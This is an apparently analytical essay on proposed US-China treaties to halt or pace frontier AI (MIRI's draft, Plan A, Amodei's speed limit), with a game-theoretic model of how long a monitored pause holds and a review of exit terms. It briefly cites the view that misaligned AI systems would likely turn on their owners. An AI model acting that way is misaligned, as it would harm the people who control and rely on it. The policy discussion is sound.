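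The paper lists the drawbacks of its proposed agreement. The world would forgo useful AI, verification could leak secrets, and companies and financial markets would lose money. Governments could also abuse their new powers over chips and researchers. The United States would give up its technological lead, although China would not catch up immediately because American companies could keep running the models they already had. The United States could no longer extend its lead, and it would have to share control of the rules equally with China, which is behind.

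That equal share is much of the treaty's appeal to Beijing. The treaty would also stop the American programme before it could automate AI research and pull far ahead. In return, China would have to stop its own frontier training and let foreigners monitor a chip industry that it is building to avoid depending on them. The proposal includes no compensation for this, so Beijing too would have to be badly frightened before it signed.

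### What the halt offers a third state

A country such as Indonesia, which has data centres but no frontier developer, would have little to give up. MIRI's draft agreement would offer it technical help and access to the members' computing clusters for socially useful work. Scher and colleagues also mention security as a possible benefit. If the country stayed out, members would refuse to sell it chips or the machinery to make them, and would ban imports of its AI services. They could then impose sanctions and visa bans.

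If the founders were the United States, China and the allies that make chips and chip machinery, they would control nearly the whole supply of both from the first day, so these penalties would not depend on a tipping point like the one for the ozone treaty. MIRI also expects the founders to pay for most of the monitoring in the early years, when it costs most. That makes membership cheaper for small countries but also gives them a reason to delay joining.

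Some people object that a halt would hand the business to firms outside the treaty. MIRI accepts that such firms could undercut more careful competitors and would lobby their governments not to join. They could make huge profits from dangerous work while everyone else shared the damage. MIRI's best answer is that these firms would lack chips. Its proposal would also make members' citizens liable to arrest for helping with banned research abroad, and would pay former AI developers to do safer research, making them harder for outsiders to recruit.

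Leaving the agreement would be much harder than leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A departing state would spend 12 months helping to neutralise its chip clusters, and members could still act against it afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms would prevent a repeat of North Korea's exit, but they would make an unsure government more reluctant to sign.

The most troubling part lets members escalate against a state that continues prohibited AI development, from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling its hardware. Doing this to a nuclear power could start a war. MIRI accepts some risk of this because it thinks a single misaligned superintelligence (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend) would be worse than nuclear war. A government that doesn't share that belief may see enforcement as more dangerous than the violation itself.

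### Plan A and the enforced tie

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* is a year-by-year story in which governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call it a recommendation rather than a prediction. They think that without such a deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

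The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, sets out how the deal would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

1. The United States and China make chip companies sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries check the sales.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and through the electricity that large data centres use.
3. They move the chips to data centres that each side can inspect, with monitoring equipment that engineers would need one or two years to finish.
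4. From the early 2030s they raise a common ceiling on AI capability, at the same time and the same rate.
5. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts and use those systems to study how to make stronger ones safe.

Each country would regulate its own companies. The monitoring hardware might add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of a new data centre, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo.

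Alexander argues that China would agree because it shares much of the United States' worry about the speed of change, and because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be in its favour. As a rough illustration, suppose that for each country winning the race is worth 10, a tie is worth 4 and losing is worth nothing, and that racing risks a catastrophe that would lower each country's total by 20. If the United States has a 70 per cent chance of winning, racing is worth 7 to it and 3 to China before accounting for that risk. China then prefers the tie even if it sees no danger, while the United States prefers it only if it puts the risk of catastrophe above 15 per cent. If China draws level, racing is worth 5 to each before the risk, and each prefers the tie once it puts the risk above 5 per cent.

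These invented numbers match a concession in the discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay critical of the plan. Someone replying for the plan's authors grants that the argument that China would want a deal would be much weaker if China caught up, or didn't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But the United States would then have more reason to want one. A tie may therefore be easiest to agree on when the race is close, provided both governments are at least somewhat afraid.

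Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks *AI 2040* confuses a shared interest with a bargain that each side has reason to accept. The US and Chinese governments might both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sets the thresholds and who inspects sites linked to the military. He thinks the plan avoids this problem by giving China much of what it would want, which makes the deal very hard for Washington to accept.

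Kokotajlo answers that the United States has its own reasons to fear winning. He thinks that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on their owners, which a nuclear arsenal is very unlikely to do. Superintelligence could also be extremely useful to a president who wanted to become a dictator at home, while nuclear weapons can't be used for that. If American leaders believed him, they would put the danger far above 15 per cent. Friedman is right about Washington today, since Trump still speaks of the race as something to win.

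The tie would also have to cover more than AI models. Alexander notes that if the American and Chinese economies started equal and grew by 150 and 100 per cent a year respectively, the American one would be about nine times as large after ten years. In the scenario, countries therefore agree to limit their growth to one doubling a year, which few governments would find easy to promise.

### Hidden chips and a deal that fails

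Alexander reports an estimate that the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. If a country had the equivalent of 2 million H100s (an invented figure), the missing 1.5 per cent would still be 30,000 chips. At 40 per cent of peak speed, those chips could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about five days.

The danger from a hidden project depends on whether other projects keep advancing. Under Plan A, the permitted projects would have about 65 times as many chips and would keep advancing, so a hidden project would struggle to catch up. Plan A's forecasters calculate that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Under MIRI's halt, a project with the same hidden chips could overtake the whole world because everyone else would have stopped. This is why Scher and colleagues insist that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the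 total. *Additional research for Plan A* says that the forecasting team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain.

Kokotajlo's team also plans for the possibility that the deal will fail. Alexander thinks it would probably fall apart if the two countries did nothing with it for fifty years. Even an earlier collapse would be dangerous, because the world might by then have ten or a hundred times as much compute, and a renewed race would go much faster than the one the deal had stopped. Kokotajlo therefore wants countries to destroy the data centres built since the deal if it breaks down. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes this as a version of MAIM, and it has a similar weakness. A government that left the deal in order to race would be unlikely to destroy its own data centres, so its rival would have to do it during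 a crisis.

Some readers think the plan leaves research too free. In a discussion with the AI Futures Project, one objected that scientists who publish everything may find a method so efficient that superhuman AI runs on modest hardware. The project replied that restricting what researchers may say to one another would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if only the two governments knew of such a method, each could use it secretly. The scenario also includes a stricter option, Plan S, which the project considers a serious proposal and possibly a better one.

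*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also discusses how the two governments would make decisions. The essay's critic finds no procedure for choosing what to permit, and the defender concedes that the arrangement has little structure but thinks it would still be much better than the present situation. In reply, Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly without trusting each other. But those officials shared an enemy, while every decision to raise the limit on AI would help some companies and countries more than others.

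A third state would probably prefer Plan A to MIRI's draft. Alexander expects other countries to follow the rules as observers without much of a vote. In exchange they would get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. Their own companies could also reach the frontier. He calls including them a nice gesture rather than a necessity, and describes the places that make chips as client states on very short leashes. That underrates countries such as the Netherlands and Japan, with which Washington had to negotiate controls on chip machinery. Kokotajlo would eventually bring in every country that controls part of the chip supply.

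### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, eleven days before Xi arrived in the United States. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments then cooperate. He modeled that cooperation on SALT, but with limits on the speed of AI self-improvement instead of on missiles. Anthropic immediately committed to hosting the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026), published two days later, gives experts' assessments of these commitments.

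A limit on the speed of AI development is better for the leader than a common ceiling. If the United States and China both halved their speed, the gap in ability would stay the same, but China would need 14 months instead of seven to cover it, so the United States could slow down without giving up its lead.

A limit on AI self-improvement would offer China an important benefit. The United States is probably closer to automating AI research, so the limit would restrain it first and remove the danger that an American lead of months suddenly becomes one of years. But China would also stay behind for longer, and would probably ask for chips or other concessions in return. A third state would have to do little to benefit from the slower race, so it would have little reason to refuse and little influence over the terms.

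Verification is harder than it was for SALT, because satellite images can't show how quickly a laboratory is improving its models. Evaluators inside the laboratory could measure this, but China would not rely on evaluators whom American companies had invited. A simpler rule might limit the share of compute that companies use for research. Kokotajlo suggests, for example, that they use 20 per cent for research and 80 per cent to serve customers. Inspectors could check this more easily, although a company could disguise some research as work for customers.

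| | MIRI's draft | Plan A | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP and no research towards superintelligence | A common ceiling that rises, then a pause in the mid-2030s | The speed at which AI improves itself |
| Inducement | Safety, use of members' computing, technical help | A tie for China; data centres, AI access and wealth for others | Safety, with less loss of position for the leader |
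| Penalty | Trade bans and sanctions, then sabotage or seizure | Loss of data centres built since the deal | Presumably, the rival speeds up again |
| Verification | Monitored chips, interviews, inspections at short notice | Audited data centres and public research | Evaluators inside companies, at first |
| Trigger | Leaders become convinced of the danger | A US president decides to act, in 2028 or 2029 in the scenario | Companies begin and governments follow |

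### Why companies ask for common rules

Employees of AI companies had called for common limits in a letter in July 2026, and OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November. Companies have a commercial reason to ask for limits on themselves. A developer that tests a model for three months before release may lose customers to one that tests for only one month. If the law requires three months of testing, every developer releases later and none loses customers by testing longer than its rivals. Companies that already pay for careful testing gain most from such a rule, much as DuPont gained from an international limit on CFCs.

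AI companies also need governments to require any slowdown, because a private agreement among competitors may break competition law, and any of them could abandon it once it was ahead. An American law would protect careful American companies from careless American competitors but not from Chinese ones, so the same reasoning supports an international agreement. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's June essay, compares politics to a wise but ponderous tree that takes a whole day to say hello. Slower development would give governments more time to write such rules.

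Some critics doubt these motives. In June Anthropic published a report, *When AI Builds Itself*, which warned that AI might be able to design its own successors within two years. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public days earlier, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, sceptics think such warnings may be a business strategy, in which Anthropic draws regulators' attention to frontier AI while still racing to develop it.

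The timing is weak evidence, because a company about to sell shares could also lose a lot if investors expected a pause. But critics have good reason to worry that companies at the frontier could support rules that keep others out, whether or not they are sincere about safety. Strict testing costs a large developer a small part of its revenue but might ruin a new one. Plan A deals with this problem best, because it makes research public and lets dozens of companies catch up. A speed limit negotiated by today's leading companies would do much more to protect them from competition.

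### The case against any treaty

Many opponents think the danger has not been shown. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he sees no real cause for concern. He takes Anthropic's evidence that AI is writing more of the company's code as a sign that the technology is useful, and he expects it to keep progressing. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of researchers at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most of those surveyed therefore put the chance lower or gave no estimate.

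MIRI replies that governments can't wait for proof, because nobody can reliably predict when a system will acquire dangerous abilities. Once someone has trained such a system, limiting training is no longer enough, and inspectors would also have to control how people use it, which is more invasive. This is a good argument for acting under uncertainty, but it doesn't show that the danger is large enough to justify a halt of several decades. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in 10,000 could accept everything MIRI says about prediction and still prefer testing and incident reports.

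Under a treaty, people would also die of diseases that more capable AI might have helped to cure, though nobody could identify these victims. Alexander supports Plan A but says that preventing technological progress has historically been one of the worst bets a society can make. He adds that delay leaves the world exposed for longer to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which AI might help to prevent.

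Kokotajlo replies that Plan A would still bring very fast progress. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85 per cent in 2032–33, and he thinks that even if AI advanced no further than today's systems, it would transform society over 20 years about as much as the internet did. These forecasts are far too speculative to settle the argument. They also offer less support for MIRI's draft, which could stop new general models for decades, although it would allow specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

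Critics also fear surveillance, and several readers of Plan A called its chip tracking Orwellian. Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that people in the technology industry too readily claim that only a dictatorship could enforce such rules. He is persuasive about large data centres, which few people own. The complaint is stronger against MIRI's draft, under which governments would monitor researchers and search for clusters that cost about $500,000. Scher and colleagues concede the risk but think the alternative is worse, because if a company built a controllable superintelligence, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology.

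A related worry is that the treaty would make two governments the permanent managers of the world's AI. MIRI defends a small Council because it can change the rules quickly, but would let it grow. India or France might reasonably ask for a deadline for that growth. Without one, they would be trusting the two most powerful members to dilute their own authority, and the nuclear powers' record on disarmament is not encouraging.

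### Political will and a conditional treaty

Both teams that wrote detailed plans admit that governments are not ready for them. Scher and colleagues say the political will does not exist. Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Kokotajlo told a Lawfare podcast that the scenario assumes the government does what his team recommends. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the scenario to a fairy tale in which leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed.

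Alexander argues in defence that governments facing a crisis tend to use whatever plan is ready. MIRI's team has also drawn up stages that begin with measures to build confidence and share information. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects this to slow China too, because he thinks Chinese progress depends largely on American progress. If he is wrong, the United States would lose some of its lead before negotiations began.

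Governments could also sign a conditional treaty, which takes effect only once agreed conditions are met. The Montreal Protocol is a simple example, since it took effect only after enough countries had ratified it. An AI treaty might take effect once the United States and China have both ratified it, once inspection equipment is working in every large data centre, or once an agreed sign of danger appears, such as a model that can do AI research without human help. Leaders who doubt the danger and leaders who worry about it could sign the same treaty, because only the worried ones would expect it to take effect.

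MIRI's argument about unpredictable abilities applies directly to a treaty that takes effect only after a sign of danger, because the sign might not appear until someone had built the dangerous model. A company or government close to the threshold would also have reason to hide its test results. Conditions about ratification and equipment are much easier to check, and they protect each government from having to stop alone. But a government that wanted to keep racing could delay the treaty for years by finding fault with the equipment.

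## A model of how long a joint pause would hold

A pause agreed between the United States and China could fail later even if the gap between them stayed the same. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, traces this danger to the chips both countries would keep adding. A country that cheated in the third year would have more compute than one that cheated in the first, so it would advance faster and leave its rival less time to respond. Gan calculates when the inspections needed to discourage cheating would cost more than the pause was worth.

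### How the follower catches up

The model has a leader and a follower six months behind. Capability runs from 0, where AI can automate the engineering part of AI research, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader is at 0 when the pause begins, and at full speed would need 18 months to reach 1. If the follower keeps working, its capability rises each month by

a × e^(γt) × φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ × (F − F_B)

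F is the leader's capability and F_B the follower's. The first part of the sum is the follower's own research:

- a is the speed of that research at the start, for a follower at level 0.
- e^(γt) is the growth in research capacity after t months. Compute doubles every six months, but Gan assumes that four times the compute only doubles the speed of research, so the speed doubles once a year.
- φ(F_B)/φ(0) is how much the follower's AI helps with research, compared with AI at level 0.

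The second part is what the follower learns from the leader, for example by distilling its models or using methods the leader discovered. This learning closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month (δ is 10.6 per cent).

At first the follower gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as it gets closer, and it must cover the last stretch through its own slower research. It therefore needs 12 months to close a six-month gap.

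### The agreement as a game

The two states then play a game with four steps:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race.
2. If it accepts, each state pays for the monitoring in advance.
3. Each decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pause or to advance in secret.
4. If one advances and monitoring reveals it in time, the other can restart its own programme, and the breakout becomes an ordinary race.

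The level of monitoring, m, is the average number of discoveries per month while someone is cheating. If m is 0.05, a discovery takes 20 months on average.

Before monitoring costs, each state gets C = 2.5 if both pause and R = 1.0 if both race. A state whose breakout succeeds gets T = 3.2, and its rival gets 0.6. These figures follow from several assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each state. Control over advanced AI is worth 4, and the two states share it equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5.

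A joint pause without monitoring is a prisoner's dilemma. Monitoring makes the threat to restart believable, because a state that discovers a breakout gets a payoff of 1.0 by racing and only 0.6 by waiting.

### Two limits on monitoring

Suppose the leader can restart at once. Its response window, w, is then the time the follower needs to catch up. The chance that nobody discovers a breakout within that window is e^(−mw). A cheat gets T if nobody does and R if somebody does, so cheating doesn't pay when

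e^(−mw) × (T − R) ≤ C − R

Taking logarithms gives the least monitoring that deters a breakout:

m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / w = 0.383 / w

Halving the window therefore doubles the monitoring required.

Cost sets the upper limit. Monitoring costs each state 27 × m, and a joint pause is worth 1.5 more than a race. A state will refuse to join if monitoring would use up that whole gain, so

m ≤ (C − R) / 27 = 0.0556

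Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.89 months. The table shows what happens as compute grows and the leader stays where it is.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Least monitoring that deters | Most each state will pay for | Can the pause hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.0556 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 0.0556 | Yes |
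| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 0.0556 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 0.0556 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.0556 | No |

By month 24, the follower's research would be four times as fast as at the start, with no change in its visible capability. Catch-up time would fall below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, enough inspectors could still deter a breakout, but neither state would pay for them.

In the model, a pause needs surprisingly little monitoring at the start. At m = 0.0319, inspectors would catch only 32 per cent of breakouts in time. A state that cheated would have a 68 per cent chance of a payoff of 3.2 and a 32 per cent chance of 1.0, an average of 2.5, which is the same as the payoff from complying. That is enough for a government that cares only about averages, but few governments would feel safe if two in three breakouts would succeed. Cutting the success rate to one in ten would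 require m = 0.19 and reduce each state's payoff by about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause.

### What moves the date

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
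| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Under matched safety research, the follower commits to as much work on making AI safe as the leader does, and lets inspectors check it. In Gan's simulations, this lowers the risk of catastrophe during a three-year joint pause by about a third. In the game, the same reduction raises the value of pausing from 2.5 to 2.6. Both states will then pay for more monitoring, and each has less to gain by cheating, so a window of 5.44 months is enough.

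If monitoring costs twice as much, the pause needs a window of 13.79 months, which is longer than the 12 months available on the first day. If it costs half as much, 3.45 months is enough. The example stops applying after month 31.8 because Gan assumes a 36-month pause, which would then end before a cheat could catch up.

A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, because it would rely on its own research, which doesn't slow down as the gap closes. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, but an agreement would be possible at the start if monitoring were half the price.

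### A five-year pause

In the model, planning a longer pause doesn't change the last date to which it would hold. When Gan doubled the planned pause from three to six years, in a version with slower AI progress, that date stayed at month 19.1. At the assumed cost, the five-year pause that Plan A calls for, from 2035 to 2040, would therefore hold for less than a third of its planned length.

Extending the follower's equation beyond Gan's example shows that the pause would hold until about month 37 if monitoring cost half as much as assumed. By month 48, catch-up time would be about two months, and the pause would hold only if monitoring cost less than a third of the assumed amount. Plan A would also pause at a much higher level of capability, after letting China catch up. Between equals, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead, so whether the pause holds depends on how large a lead would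 be decisive. If a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, the pause holds until month 12.4, but if six months are enough, it can't hold at all at this monitoring cost.

Under Plan A, the data centres built since the deal would be destroyed if the deal collapsed, as a safeguard against accumulated compute. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes two ways to do this: switches that a rival controls, or building new data centres in third countries, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Both might discourage a state from openly leaving the deal, but they would help against a secret breakout only if someone discovered it in time. Limiting chip production would address the cause directly, because catch-up time in the model stops shrinking if research capacity stops growing.

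The model may also underestimate how long a closely inspected pause would hold, because it lets the follower run its whole normal research programme in secret. If a cheat had only the 1.5 per cent of chips that Plan A's inspectors might miss, its own research would run at about an eighth of the normal speed. Making up the difference would take three years of growth, moving the last date from month 19 to about month 55. However, such a small project would be harder to find, so each detection might cost more.

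Better training methods could also let a cheater do more with those few chips. Otto and Koopmanschap (2026), in *Is a pause enforceable?*, suggest that every such policy may have a breakdown point, where training runs become too small for governments to detect.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan describes the numbers as inputs to a scenario, not estimates. The follower's lag and catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which judges that the American lead is four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. Nobody has measured how much of the follower's progress comes from the leader, so Gan infers the share from those two judgements. The result is sensitive to them, and a simpler version of the model gives 94 per cent for a four-month lead and 58 per cent for an eight-month one.

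The values for survival and control aren't based on evidence. The monitoring price of 27 isn't in dollars, so one can't compare it directly with Plan A's estimate of single-digit billions for the first monitoring hardware, given in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The price also leaves out the secrets that inspection exposes, which Coe and Vaynman emphasise. The model treats every discovery as true, whereas real inspectors would sometimes raise false alarms.

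A breakout may also matter less than the game assumes. In one simulation, the follower cheats from the first day while the leader waits the full three years. The follower overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches level 1 first, in month 39.6. Cheating is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

Greater fear of a race doesn't always make a pause easier to keep. In the scenario behind the main example, a race leads to catastrophe 80 per cent of the time, a higher risk than the example itself uses. At that level of risk, a leader that discovered a breakout would at first rather keep waiting than join the race. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race would be safe enough to make the leader's threat to join it believable, and the pause could hold from then until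 month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race leads to catastrophe 28 per cent of the time, a pause is worth so little that it can hold only until month 0.1.

Even when the payoffs favour a pause, mutual racing remains a stable outcome, as in a stag hunt. The model therefore shows when an agreement is possible, but not whether governments would reach one. It comes from a single-author preprint. It also treats each review of the agreement separately, so it doesn't account for the fact that governments expecting a pause to fail in month 19 might start preparing in month 12.

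The shrinking window is a more robust result than any of the dates, because it appears in every variation that starts with some time to respond and in which compute keeps growing.

### Ways out of an agreement

Before they join, governments will also want to know how a limit could end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a cap on training compute signed by China and the members of NATO, with some weaker AI developers outside it. Parties would raise the cap in steps once they met agreed conditions. Finke examined the exit terms of arms control and environmental treaties and found none that set out conditions for ending the whole treaty. Most only cover how a dissatisfied member can leave.

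Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria. The most important is accuracy, meaning whether the condition shows that the danger has really fallen. The others, in order of importance, are how much freedom the condition leaves each state, how easily everyone can check it, and whether earlier treaties have used it successfully.

| Condition for easing the limit | Accuracy | Freedom for states | Ease of checking | Precedent |
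|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Low or medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety research and society's readiness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a new body writes later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

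Progress in safety is the most accurate condition for lifting the limit, but nobody has agreed on how to measure it. States could let a council of experts decide, though a government that disagreed with the council would feel it had lost control. An absence of incidents is easier to check, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could stage an incident. An absence of incidents would also be weak evidence that stronger models would be safe.

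Finke therefore combines a five-year limit with a right to withdraw. During the five years, a new organisation would draft conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. A state could withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members should have time to respond if an outsider began building one. Finke would drop the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

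These terms would make joining less frightening, since no government would be giving up frontier AI for good. But a state that wanted to race could reject every draft and wait out the five years. If compute had doubled every six months, the race would then resume with about 1,000 times as much compute. Plan A has a safer default because, according to Rodriguez and Cox, its pause can continue indefinitely if researchers still don't know how to make stronger AI safe. A sceptical government would find such a pause much harder to sign up to.

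### What to offer first

In Gan's example, halving the price of monitoring prolongs the pause more than any other change in the table, and each extra month a state needs to restart its programme shortens the pause by about four months. Governments could therefore start by making verification cheaper and faster, funding inspection equipment and agreeing on how to handle an alarm before they negotiate payments. Keeping a programme ready to restart could also prolong the pause, but it helps a state that wants to cheat.

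Joint safety research is another good early offer, because it benefits both countries without changing which is ahead. But safety research can also make models more capable. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring developers to publish nearly all of this work, so that any company using it to improve its models would share the gains with its competitors. Exit terms are even easier to offer, and by Finke's reasoning they matter most to governments that doubt the danger.

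Payments become useful when one state gains less from the pause. If the leader could expect 55 per cent of the control over AI after an open race, the follower would be more tempted to cheat, and Gan finds the pause would hold only until month 10.8. By the same formulas, the pause could hold until about month 16 if the leader paid the follower 0.1 for keeping to it.

Chips are a much worse reward for a close follower. Doubling the follower's compute would speed up its own research as much as six months of growth, so in the main example the pause would fail in month 12.9 instead of month 18.9.
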